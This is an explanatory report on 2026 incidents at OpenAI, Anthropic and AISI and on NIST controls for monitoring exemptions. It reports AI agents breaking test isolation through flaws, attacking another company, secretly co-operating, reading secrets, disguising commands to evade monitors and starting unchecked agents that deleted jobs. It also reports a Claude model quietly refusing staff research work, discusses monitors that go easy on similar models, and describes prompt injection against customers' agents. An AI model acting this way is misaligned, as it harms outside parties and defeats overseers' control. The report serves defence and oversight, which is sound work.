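| AISI | Open on purpose | General security alert | About three days |

Weak isolation best explains Anthropic's incidents. The company believes that none of them would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended, and this seems right, because the models used a connection that was already open. The same mistake affected OpenAI, which reports that one of its models also attacked a real website during an exercise at Irregular, after a fictional target was given the same name as a real domain. Checking the connection before the tests began could have prevented all of these attacks.

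Weak isolation explains less of what happened at OpenAI. The company had restricted its agents' internet access, but they got around the restrictions through previously unknown flaws. When it closed one route in July, they found another within two days. Better isolation would have made the attack harder, but a company that tests agents on their ability to find unknown flaws should expect them to find some in the test environment.

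Misalignment explains why the agents took advantage of these openings. A well-behaved agent with an accidental internet connection would have left other people's computers alone, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Training may have made matters worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the main model's training runs and found that probing of forbidden systems had become more common, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards for it. Better training should help, but Anthropic's results suggest it won't remove the problem soon. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Organisations also often run these tests before they know how well a model behaves, so they can't rely on its good behaviour to keep the tests safe.

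All three organisations lacked a monitor that followed the agents' reasoning and could interrupt a run. This probably did the most harm at Anthropic, where no alert led to the discovery, and at AISI, where a live monitor might have saved three days.

At OpenAI, slow escalation seems to have mattered more than missing monitoring. Staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the company shut down the package service on 5 July. If the leaders handling that response had known what their colleagues had seen, they might not have restarted the tests two days later. They might still have restarted them, since few people expected agents to attack another company. But by then OpenAI had already seen its agents reach the internet without permission, co-operate in secret and take over an internal service.

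The alerts that did arrive during these tests came from ordinary security tools, which watched for network scans, misused credentials and strange traffic. Nobody had configured those tools to ignore the test environments. On 27 June the monitoring worked until a person had to decide whether to stop a test.

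## Everyday model use by staff, contractors and approved customers

Tests of hacking ability are a small part of AI model use. Staff at AI companies use them to write code, contractors talk to them to produce training data, and customers build products on them. The companies monitor much of this use, but they check some of these people less than others. In one case, this happened because of a setting that nobody noticed for eleven months.

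### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including the agent's written reasoning. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. After hundreds of requests for the time, one agent began telling the user to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. The company had found no real sabotage and no agent with aims beyond its task. METR reached a similar conclusion about four companies' agents at around the same time.

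However, the 99.9% figure covered only coding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later were taking part in research evaluations, which the figure left out. OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more than coding, but anyone who took it as the share of all its agents' activity would have been badly misled.

The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom setups and from agents running on local machines. OpenAI said it was working to close this coverage gap. If 1,000 employees used coding agents equally, a company could monitor 99.9% of the traffic and still miss everything one of them did with the agents. Someone who needs a custom setup is also probably doing unusual work, which may be riskier than average.

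A monitor can also read a session and miss what is wrong with it. OpenAI's monitor flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, and more. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, describes an experiment in which Anthropic staff asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but did not invent new ones, and staff discovered its refusals only three days later. Having someone deliberately try to evade a monitor is a harder test, which OpenAI called a high priority.

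A model may also be too lenient with models like itself, as Claude Opus 4.8 was in some of Lynch and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI therefore checks each session with several monitors, including older models, but still relies mainly on its strongest. It reasons, in part, that the misconduct it sees comes from models focusing too much on finishing their task, so a monitor with the same fault should still try to finish its monitoring. This argument would fail if the monitor had longer-term aims and recognised that the agent it was checking shared them.

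### Coverage at Anthropic

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible" and listed internal monitoring among the protections. The monitoring included automatic checks on how staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to an appendix in the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length, coverage ranges from all of some kinds of traffic to a very small sample of others, and some staff are not covered.

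Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. AI monitors look for behavior such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or making an agent harder to observe. Other software then removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. Some filtering is unavoidable when nearly all alarms are false, as Axelsson's arithmetic showed, but any filter may also discard real alarms.

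Monitoring some uses more closely than others can make sense, because an agent that can change the company's code deserves more attention than a chatbot correcting grammar. thezvi accepts this but objects to leaving any kind of activity entirely unexamined, and proposes that every output have a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems.

Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls this reasonable but a notable gap in transparency. Both points seem right. A fixed weakness, unlike random sampling, is useful to anyone who learns of it, but withholding the details means outsiders have to rely on somebody who has seen the full version.

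In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Under these terms, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the monitoring worked as described. METR expects different terms in future.

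Anthropic gave much more access to a less independent reviewer. According to The Next Web, it let Claude Mythos 5 search its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The model's 24-minute review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected to the complete redaction of an incident that it considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model has a conflict of interest in assessing Claude models, as the review acknowledged, so its criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

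Even a monitor that covers all use depends on the reliability of the record it reads. During training, a scoring process rewards a model for good results. If the scorer can also see the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. thezvi reports that scorers were mistakenly given access to the reasoning in the training of several Claude models, including in about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes this made that model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. The company had previously thought it had fixed nearly all the causes, but then found more.

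### An agent nobody was watching

The August report also describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, working outside the monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off. These agents weren't monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that people had set running on the cluster. Anthropic learned about the agents because of the deletion.

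Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company cannot confirm it because there is no monitoring record. Whether it was a mistake matters because Anthropic does not count an honest mistake as misalignment. If the agent's reasoning had been recorded, an investigator might have settled the question in a few minutes.

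It is unclear whether this employee was unmonitored because of an exemption or a gap in coverage. Either way, the first agent inherited the employee's lack of monitoring, as did all the agents it started, and the employee may not have known how many there were.

Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. These controls would help even where nobody is monitoring. But the company's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on its most sensitive clusters. Its plans for when AI can do much more of its research include logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for misconduct by people as well as models.

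### Contractors without classifiers

AI companies pay many people to talk with their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. Anthropic finds many of its raters through outside vendors. In May 2025, it began releasing models with classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any conversation on its human feedback platforms.

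Around 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They had been vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic. Anthropic now says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be attackers it worries about.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for its own teams. For 50,000 outsiders, it turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. If the logging had stayed on, the first dangerous request to go through unblocked might have revealed the mistake.

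The February report appeared while the classifiers were still off. It rated the risk of someone using Anthropic's models to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". One protection it listed was that Anthropic manually vetted users it had exempted from the classifiers. This was presumably true of customers who had asked for an exemption, but not of contractors who had received one by accident. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

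After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the transcript | Marked high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

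Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is good evidence that contractors were not openly asking for help with biological weapons on a large scale, since Sonnet 5 would probably have flagged many more conversations otherwise.

The evidence is weaker for a careful person in a red-teaming job, whose work was to ask for dangerous information. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got such a job with one of its vendors. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reviewer who read one of the ten might not have recognised it, because real and test requests can look identical. Anthropic also seems to have set aside the 757 transcripts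 from its own teams because of who wrote them, which was another exemption based on identity, though it may well have been right.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It believes that a model could give meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi agrees that long interaction is more dangerous but thinks a single exchange could also matter, because a capable group might be stuck on only one or two problems. Short conversations are also less reassuring because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a long project over dozens of brief conversations. A review that judges each transcript separately could easily miss that.

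Anthropic could review eleven months of use only because it had kept the conversations. The setting had removed only the warnings. The company had no such record of the agent that deleted the jobs on its cluster.

Since the discovery, Anthropic thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. It says it published the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that rivals have no similar failures, since Anthropic had published a risk report without noticing this one.

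### Access to Mythos Preview through a vendor

Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms in April 2026. After an outside tip, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release.

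The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it, without the biological classifiers, for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody took the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), reached customer data or broke into its core networks. It reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and worries more that someone may have used its answers to train a rival model.

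Anthropic responded very quickly, but it learned of the access only because someone outside the company reported it. Any monitoring of the vendors' platform had either missed the access or not led anyone to act on it. The contractors had a legitimate reason to be on the platform, so their logins alone would not have looked suspicious. The model they were using would have been a better sign, because someone hired to rate one model's answers has no obvious reason to use another.

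This incident involved only a few people, compared with 50,000 in the classifier incident, but those few knew they were going beyond what Anthropic had allowed. The other contractors may not have known that the classifiers were off.

### Customers who apply for weaker safeguards

These contractors were given or took access that Anthropic never meant them to have. Some customers get weaker safeguards openly, by applying for them. Security professionals have a strong case, because a request to analyse malware can look much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Blocking both leaves the defender worse off if the attacker can switch to a less restricted model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* similarly argues that equally capable models are already freely available. That comparison is the blogger's opinion, and the argument is weaker for any model that is more capable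 than the alternatives.

Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security, look for vulnerabilities in their own software or sort through security alerts. Qualifying security professionals can join its Cyber Verification Program, which also gives them models with fewer blocking classifiers. The programme now has three tiers of access instead of one, so members who need only a little more freedom don't have to receive all of it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves the same purpose.

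A company that relaxes blocking for verified users could record more of what they do and review it more closely. If it instead monitors them less closely because they are verified, those users get a monitoring exemption as well as weaker blocks.

Anthropic also lets some users run models without the classifiers that guard against biological and chemical weapons. It vets them by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate and follows Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its information. The last check matters most for guarding against stolen credentials, because an honest laboratory with careless security could let a thief use its exemption. But an organisation's security can get worse after the check, for example when the administrator who managed its keys leaves.

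Vetting organisations isn't enough, because thieves can steal logins from honest ones. Suppose an AI company approves 500 organisations and 200 people in each can use the exemption, for a total of 100,000 logins. If thieves steal one login in 10,000 each year, they gain ten exempt logins a year, even if all 500 organisations are honest. Sharing credentials can also make theft harder to detect. If a security team of 20 shares one key, the AI company sees a single user working on many projects at all hours, so a thief's requests may not stand out.

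An attacker may not need to steal a login, because they could hide instructions in a web page and wait for an exempt customer's agent to read them. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One of its arguments is that if people could reliably hijack other customers' agents, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free use of the models, and there is no sign that anyone has succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against a large, dependable operation but weaker evidence against a single targeted attempt, because someone who wants free computing needs thousands of successful requests, while an attacker stuck on one problem may need only a few.

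### Customers who don't want anyone to read their data

Other approved customers want confidentiality and get it through arrangements such as zero data retention or Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring, which ends review by the company's staff. Both leave more of the work of detecting misuse to the customer. If a thief uses a law firm's key to write malicious software under modified abuse monitoring, no Microsoft employee will read the flagged requests and notice that they are unusual for a law firm. The firm can still catch the thief if it keeps its own logs and someone reads them. A large bank may do this better than Microsoft could, because it knows which of its programs should be using the model. A small firm may have nobody to read the logs, though it may also be less likely to get approval.

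Zero retention may also put the customer in more danger than it realises. Anthropic says it has seen people use a compromised account or key to attack the customer it belonged to, including its systems, data, employees and clients. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. A bank that insists on zero retention therefore keeps its secrets from the AI company but loses one way of learning that someone has stolen its key.

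One reason the AI company itself wants a longer record is to detect distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and noticeably improves the other model at high-risk tasks. Each transcript could look like an innocent coding exercise, so checks on single requests would probably miss the pattern.

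According to the same commentary, the need to look across many requests is a standard argument for keeping security logs, but its author expects Anthropic's move to 30-day storage to drive away some highly regulated customers. If they move to a company that stores nothing, Anthropic's records will improve, but fewer of the riskier conversations will be recorded anywhere. Whether this happens depends largely on whether competitors adopt similar rules.

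Some of the problems that companies have found also lasted much longer than 30 days. The contractors' classifiers were off for eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted those conversations after 30 days, its review could have covered less than a tenth of that period, and under zero retention it would have had nothing to review.

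## How to grant an exemption that can still be checked

Anthropic had kept its contractors' conversations, but nobody there had noticed that the contractors were exempt. An exemption is much easier to check if the organisation records everything done under it and writes down that the exemption exists, why it exists, and when it ends.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to test how well its new model can break into computer networks. Omar, who leads the evaluation team, asks the security department to switch off the safeguards for a week. Priya, who handles these requests, asks him which safeguards he means. The classifiers that block hacking would stop the model at its first step, so the team needs those off. But during the test, the company can still record what the model does and have a second model read the record. Attacks on the practice machines will also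 set off hundreds of alarms, and Omar doesn't want them to wake the on-call staff.

Switching off the classifiers removes a block but leaves monitoring unchanged. Silencing the alarms is a monitoring exemption, because the same attack anywhere else in the company would get an immediate response. Priya writes an entry that covers both changes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Omar, with a named deputy |
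| Reason | Blocking would hide what the model can do; alarms about the practice machines would swamp the on-call staff |
| Scope | Up to 200 runs of one version of the model, each under its own identity, against 12 practice machines with no internet access |
| Block removed | The classifiers still judge each action but no longer stop it |
| Monitoring step relaxed | Response: staff review alarms about the 12 machines once a day instead of immediately |
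| Monitoring kept | Full recording of actions, reasoning and network traffic, with automatic reading during the run |
| Compensating control | A network monitor pauses any run that tries to reach another machine; a duty officer from security is present during runs |
| Expiry | Friday at 17:00, or after the 200th run if that comes sooner |
| Approval | Priya and a manager outside Omar's team |
| Who may stop the test | Omar, his deputy, the duty officer or anyone on call in security, acting alone |
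| Who may restart it | Omar and Priya together |

On Wednesday, one of the runs tries to reach a server that distributes software packages, and the network monitor pauses it. The duty officer looks up the entry for the run's identity and sees that the server isn't one of the 12 machines. She doesn't have to decide whether contacting a package server is normal for a hacking test, because the server is out of scope either way. She stops every run, since the others use the same model and may try the same thing. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let their test continue in a similar situation. A written limit might not have changed their minds, but it would have given them a clear reason to stop.

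Omar and Priya find that someone left a network route open, so they close it and restart the test on Thursday. At 17:00 on Friday, with 30 runs unfinished, the classifiers automatically start blocking again, and Priya checks this by sending a request they should block. Omar has to apply again for the remaining runs and explain what happened on Wednesday. Extending the old entry would be quicker, but temporary exemptions become permanent that way. If the company grants ten one-week exemptions a month, only two or three are active at any time when they end on schedule, but 120 are active after a year if nobody ends them.

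### Two NIST guides

Priya didn't have to invent most of this. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), tells organisations to assign managers to accounts, agree the rules of a penetration test before it begins, and have a senior official explicitly accept the risk of running a system. But it leaves most of the numbers blank, so each organisation decides how often to review its accounts and how soon to disable an unused one. A company could comply fully and still review its exemptions only once every ten years. The catalogue is a good checklist, but complying with it is weak evidence that a company is secure.

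NIST is also planning overlays, which are selections of these controls adapted to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes one overlay for single AI agents and another for groups of agents. In October 2026, the project offered an outline only for predictive AI. For now, companies must work out themselves how rules about users apply to agents. Many of these rules carry over easily, because the catalogue often covers programs that act on a user's behalf.

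NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) says an organisation should never trust implicitly and should keep re-evaluating the trust it gives. It compares an "implicit trust zone" to an airport's boarding area, where staff treat everyone as safe because they have all passed the checkpoint. An exempt area is similar. NIST advises making implicit trust zones as small as possible, and Omar's exemption covers only 12 machines for five days. But zero trust mainly governs whether to allow a request. NIST acknowledges that a malicious insider may still reach whatever their account is allowed to reach, so someone has to watch what approved users do.

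### Separate switches for blocking and recording

For Anthropic's contractors, a single setting turned off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging. With separate settings for blocking and logging, a mistake with one leaves the other working. NIST has a similar control for emergencies, called an audited override. People in certain roles may bypass an access control, for example when someone's life is in danger, but the system records that they did.

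Omar's classifiers work the same way, since they still check the model's actions and record the results. This also helps the evaluation, because Omar can find out before the model's release how often the classifiers would have stopped it.

Recording can also fail without anyone switching it off, for example when a disk fills up. NIST asks organisations to alert someone when this happens and to decide in advance what else to do, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down or carrying on without a record. A hospital may have to carry on because its staff need the system to treat patients. Omar's runs should stop as soon as recording fails, because a hacking test can wait.

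### An identity for each agent

If all 200 runs shared one login, the duty officer would know on Wednesday that some agent had contacted the package server, but not which one. NIST advises organisations to consider this lack of accountability before allowing shared accounts. CyberScoop reports that joint government guidance on AI agents recommends giving each agent a verified, cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials.

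Software can create an account when each run begins and remove it afterwards, so nobody has to create 200 accounts by hand. Each account should be linked to its run, the model version and the exemption entry. An investigator can then start from a single log line and find out who approved the test and what its limits were.

A separate identity is less useful if it is easy to steal. NIST warns that a software agent may need only a key where a human administrator would also need a second proof of identity. The company can make a stolen key less useful by restricting each key to one test machine and one run.

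### Privileges that expire with the task

People rarely complain about having too much access, as Lampson pointed out, so a company can't rely on them to give it back. NIST recommends that systems disable temporary accounts automatically after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator".

Access may continue past its expiry date if a system relies on a stale approval. NIST tells organisations to find another way to cut off access where this matters. Under zero trust, the system keeps checking during the session, for example when an agent asks for something new or starts behaving oddly.

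NIST also has a control that limits how long a program may run without supervision. It suits tests whose normal length is known. If Omar's runs usually take three hours, someone should look at one that is still going after six.

The company can also rebuild each practice machine from a clean copy after every run, so that one agent can't leave notes or programs for the next. It has to rebuild any service the runs share as well. OpenAI's agents left their notes on a shared package service, and rebuilding only the test machines would not have removed them. Expiry also doesn't recover anything an agent has already copied. If an agent found a working password during its run, the password's owner has to change it.

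### Logs that the monitored party can't alter

Nickolas Sharp was able to change how Ubiquiti kept the logs of his own actions. NIST lists several ways to prevent this. An organisation can store logs on a separate machine, preferably with a different operating system so that one flaw doesn't expose both machines. It can write them to media that nobody can overwrite, give most administrators read-only access, and require two people to approve any deletion.

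The logging system can also make tampering visible by signing a hash of each record with a secret key. A hash is a short string calculated from the record, and changing even one character of the record produces a different string. Anyone with the matching public key can later recalculate the hash and check it against the signed one. If they differ, someone has changed the record or the hash. An administrator without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered record.

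A signed hash can't restore a deleted record, and it doesn't show that the original record was true. If an agent writes its own activity report, the signature proves only that nobody has edited the report since. Omar's entry therefore includes a separate record of network traffic, made by equipment that the agents can't reach.

The company also has to keep the logs long enough, since a problem can take months to surface, as Anthropic's January incident did. It could reasonably keep the logs of an exempt test longer than its other logs, especially if the test uses a fictional network and raises few privacy concerns.

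### Alerts on entry and two-person approval

A company that monitors an exempt area less closely should keep a closer watch on who enters it. Suppose half of all harm occurs in exempt areas, where the company catches none of it, and the company catches 80% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is then 40%. Entry alerts that stop half of the harmful actors in exempt areas in time would raise that rate to 65%.

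The system doesn't need to raise an alert for each of Omar's 200 runs, because it can compare each login with the exemption entry. It should raise an alert if an unlisted identity logs in or a listed one is active on Saturday. NIST describes a similar control that limits an account to certain days or hours and raises an alert if someone uses it outside those times. A login alert won't catch an approved agent that misbehaves after logging in, such as the one that contacted the package server.

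Someone who can add an account to the list of exemptions doesn't need to break into an exempt area. So two people should approve any change that weakens monitoring, whether it is a new exemption, a silenced alarm or a deleted log. If an AI model reads the logs, the rule should also cover changes to that model's instructions, since one added sentence could make it ignore a whole team's activity. NIST lists two-person approval among the controls on who may change a system. It also recommends the practice as a protection against insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

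Requiring two approvals adds delay, and NIST warns about doing so when public safety depends on an immediate response. Omar's entry mostly avoids this problem because it lets one person stop the test, though restarting it takes two. One person should likewise be able to tighten monitoring at any time.

The second approver also has to understand the request and be free to refuse it. A junior colleague who approves 50 of their manager's requests a day adds very little protection. An agent should not decide for itself when it needs approval. According to the guidance CyberScoop describes, the system's designers should decide that, and a human should approve high-impact actions.

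### Harmless test events

A monitor may raise no alarms because nothing is wrong or because it has stopped working. NIST recommends testing anti-malware software by introducing a harmless sample, then checking that the software detects it and that someone receives a report. The second check is important because a detector can work while its alerts go to a former employee.

In Omar's test, a harmless program could try once an hour to contact an address outside the 12 machines. Another program, which has the schedule, would check that each alert arrives and then close it. If an alert were missing, the runs would stop. Someone would then find out about a complete failure of the monitor within about an hour.

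Test events have to take the same route as the activity they represent. A harmless request that Anthropic's classifiers should have flagged, sent from an ordinary contractor's account, would probably have exposed that failure on the first day. The same request from another account might have been flagged as expected and given false reassurance.

A few successful tests don't show that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that misses 14% of test events will still catch 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 successes in a row, and those would cover only the kinds of event it had thought to test.

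Staff and agents must not be able to pass off real activity as a test. If analysts know that harmless alerts arrive every hour, they may assume that an unexpected one is harmless too. The checking program should therefore close an alert only if it matches a scheduled event exactly, including a secret code that the agents can't read.

### Who watches the monitoring staff and executives

Priya can approve exemptions and her colleagues can silence alarms, so they are well placed to hide harm. NIST recommends extra monitoring for privileged users because they can do more damage than other users. It also warns that privileged users can interfere with audits of their own actions, and advises letting only a few of them manage logging.

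NIST suggests using a separate system to analyse the full text of the commands that administrators type. A command's name may reveal very little, since the same delete command can remove a temporary file or a month of logs.

Someone has to read that analysis, and that person may need monitoring too. A company can avoid an endless chain of reviewers by having two groups check each other. Its internal auditors can have access to records of everything the monitoring staff do, without being able to change any system, while the monitoring staff watch the auditors' accounts like anyone else's. Neither group can easily hide misconduct without the other's help. They could still collude or miss the same problems, so an occasional outside review is useful. NIST says independent assessors should have no conflict of interest and should not assess their own work. Auditors who report to the head of security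 would struggle to meet that standard when reviewing the security department.

Senior executives are harder to watch because they can promote or dismiss the people watching them. Williams supervised the inquiry into his own thefts at Trenchant. A company can instead send alerts about an executive to someone whose job the executive doesn't control, such as the chair of the board's audit committee. The same person should approve any exemption that covers the executive. NIST also describes joint authorisation, in which several senior officials share a decision to accept a risk, and at least one can come from another organisation.

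Executives can also do their jobs with less access. A chief executive may need to see the company's plans but rarely needs to read or change its security logs. These arrangements work less well if the founder also controls the board, because the founder may then be able to replace the audit committee's chair as easily as they could replace an analyst.

### Cost, alert fatigue and privacy

The largest expense in Omar's test is probably the duty officer, who spends about 40 hours on it. That time is easy to justify for a test that could end in an attack on another company, but it would be excessive for a vulnerability scanner, which needs only a short entry with an owner, a narrow rule and an expiry date. NIST likewise says that monitoring should be scaled to the importance of the system.

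A slow process also creates risks. If Priya takes three weeks to answer, Omar's team may run the test on a machine that nobody monitors. Companies don't have to rebuild everything at once. NIST expects most organisations to combine zero trust with older defences indefinitely, and recommends starting with the most valuable data.

The added checks could make alert fatigue worse. Omar's test involves 200 logins and about 40 hourly test events. If each produced an alert that took an analyst five minutes, analysts would spend 20 hours on alerts the company expected. Software can compare nearly all of these alerts with the entry and the schedule, so people see only the mismatches. This works only if someone keeps the entries accurate.

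Privacy is a stronger objection, since better records of agents can also reveal more about employees. NIST acknowledges that monitoring for unusual account behaviour may reveal things about people that the organisation didn't know. It recommends assessing these risks, leaving unnecessary personal details out of the logs and taking legal advice before recording whole sessions. It adds that an organisation may need to inform its staff or get their consent.

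These steps limit the harm but don't remove it. A company can reduce it further by recording that someone opened a file but not storing the file's contents, though an investigator may need them later. When an organisation isn't allowed to review its own records, NIST suggests that another organisation with the authority to review them may do so instead. That could help when an exemption is meant to protect confidentiality, if the parties can agree on a reviewer.

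### Distorted tests and a new target

Omar might object that a model will behave better than usual if it detects the monitoring. The company can hide the monitor's verdicts from the model, but it can't always hide that a run has paused. It can at least record which runs paused and analyse them separately.

Cutting off the internet may distort the results more, because the agents can't download tools as AISI's agents could. Omar can copy common tools to the practice network beforehand, but the agents will sometimes need one that isn't there. That loss of realism seems acceptable for most tests, because with internet access the company would be relying on a monitor to stop an attack on a stranger's computer in time.

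The monitoring system may also attract attackers. NIST warns that stored network records can help an intruder plan an attack, and that the tool that manages access rules can reveal which accounts are most valuable. A list of exemptions is at least as useful to an intruder, because it shows where monitoring is lighter. This concern also applies to AI agents, since OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security tool in July.

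NIST recommends keeping such information under the strictest access rules. The duty officer still needs to consult Omar's entry, but she can look up one identity at a time without browsing the whole list. If the company also reviews a random sample of activity in exempt areas, someone who steals the list can't be sure that their activity there will go unreviewed.

An attacker could also try to disable monitoring by flooding it with data until its storage is full. In Omar's test, this would only stop the runs. But if an online shop shut down whenever logging failed, an attacker could close it by filling a disk. NIST suggests a warning before storage runs out and a backup logging system, which would let the shop stay open without losing its records.

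### How good the evidence is

Most of these mechanisms rest on engineering judgement. NIST explains why its controls should help but doesn't report how much they reduce losses. NIST and 24 collaborators have also built 19 example zero-trust systems from commercial products. This is good evidence that companies can build such systems, but not that the systems prevent many intrusions.

| Mechanism | Controls in SP 800-53 | Basis |
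|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | AC-3(10), AU-12 | Judgement, supported by the failure at Anthropic |
| An identity for each agent | AC-2(9), AU-10, IA-9 | Judgement; shared accounts plainly make it harder to tell who acted |
| Expiring privileges | AC-2(2), AC-2(6), AC-3(8) | Shorter exposure by design; effect on losses unmeasured |
| Protected logs | AU-9, AU-11 | Judgement, supported by cases such as Sharp's |
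| Alerts on entry | AC-2(11), AC-2(12) | Judgement |
| Two-person approval | AC-3(2), AU-9(5), CM-5(4) | Judgement |
| Harmless test events | SI-3(6), SI-4(9) | Companies can measure the results themselves |
| Extra monitoring of privileged users | SI-4(20) | Indirect: frauds exposed by active monitoring ended sooner |

The fraud figures are correlations from ACFE and cover all kinds of staff. The evidence about AI monitors is more direct but very limited, because Anthropic checked its newer safeguards against only three of its own incidents.

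A company can get better evidence by comparing exempt and ordinary areas with test events. Suppose it places the same harmless but suspicious program in ten areas of each kind, without telling the analysts. If they respond to nine of the programs in ordinary areas and only three in exempt ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The company would have good reason to think that its exemptions were delaying or preventing a response, and could examine the seven programs missed in exempt areas to find which monitoring step failed.

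## Security proposals and rules for AI companies

Omar and Priya's company wants to track its exemptions, but other companies may need outside pressure to do so. A rule helps only if it applies where companies grant exemptions, which can include work by trusted staff, unreleased models and test runs. The failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in training runs, tests and contractors' conversations, so rules that covered only the public product would have missed them.

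A policy that mentions internal use can still overlook models being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the company's policy on severe risks when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time of the framework's release, praised the policy for giving a prominent place to misalignment during internal deployment but criticized its safeguards as too vague to be much of a commitment. People usually take "internal deployment" to mean that staff use a model for their work, so someone applying the policy might not think of models under test, which also run inside the company.

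### OpenAI's measures

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped was unmonitored because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The tests therefore seem to have gone unmonitored because OpenAI misjudged the risk, not because it especially trusted the people running them.

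OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a stronger model, might have critical hacking ability. It requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday use by staff.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes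 that the alert is false.

An hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in about five and a half hours. At that rate, they might still have read about 170 under the new rule, which is far fewer but enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

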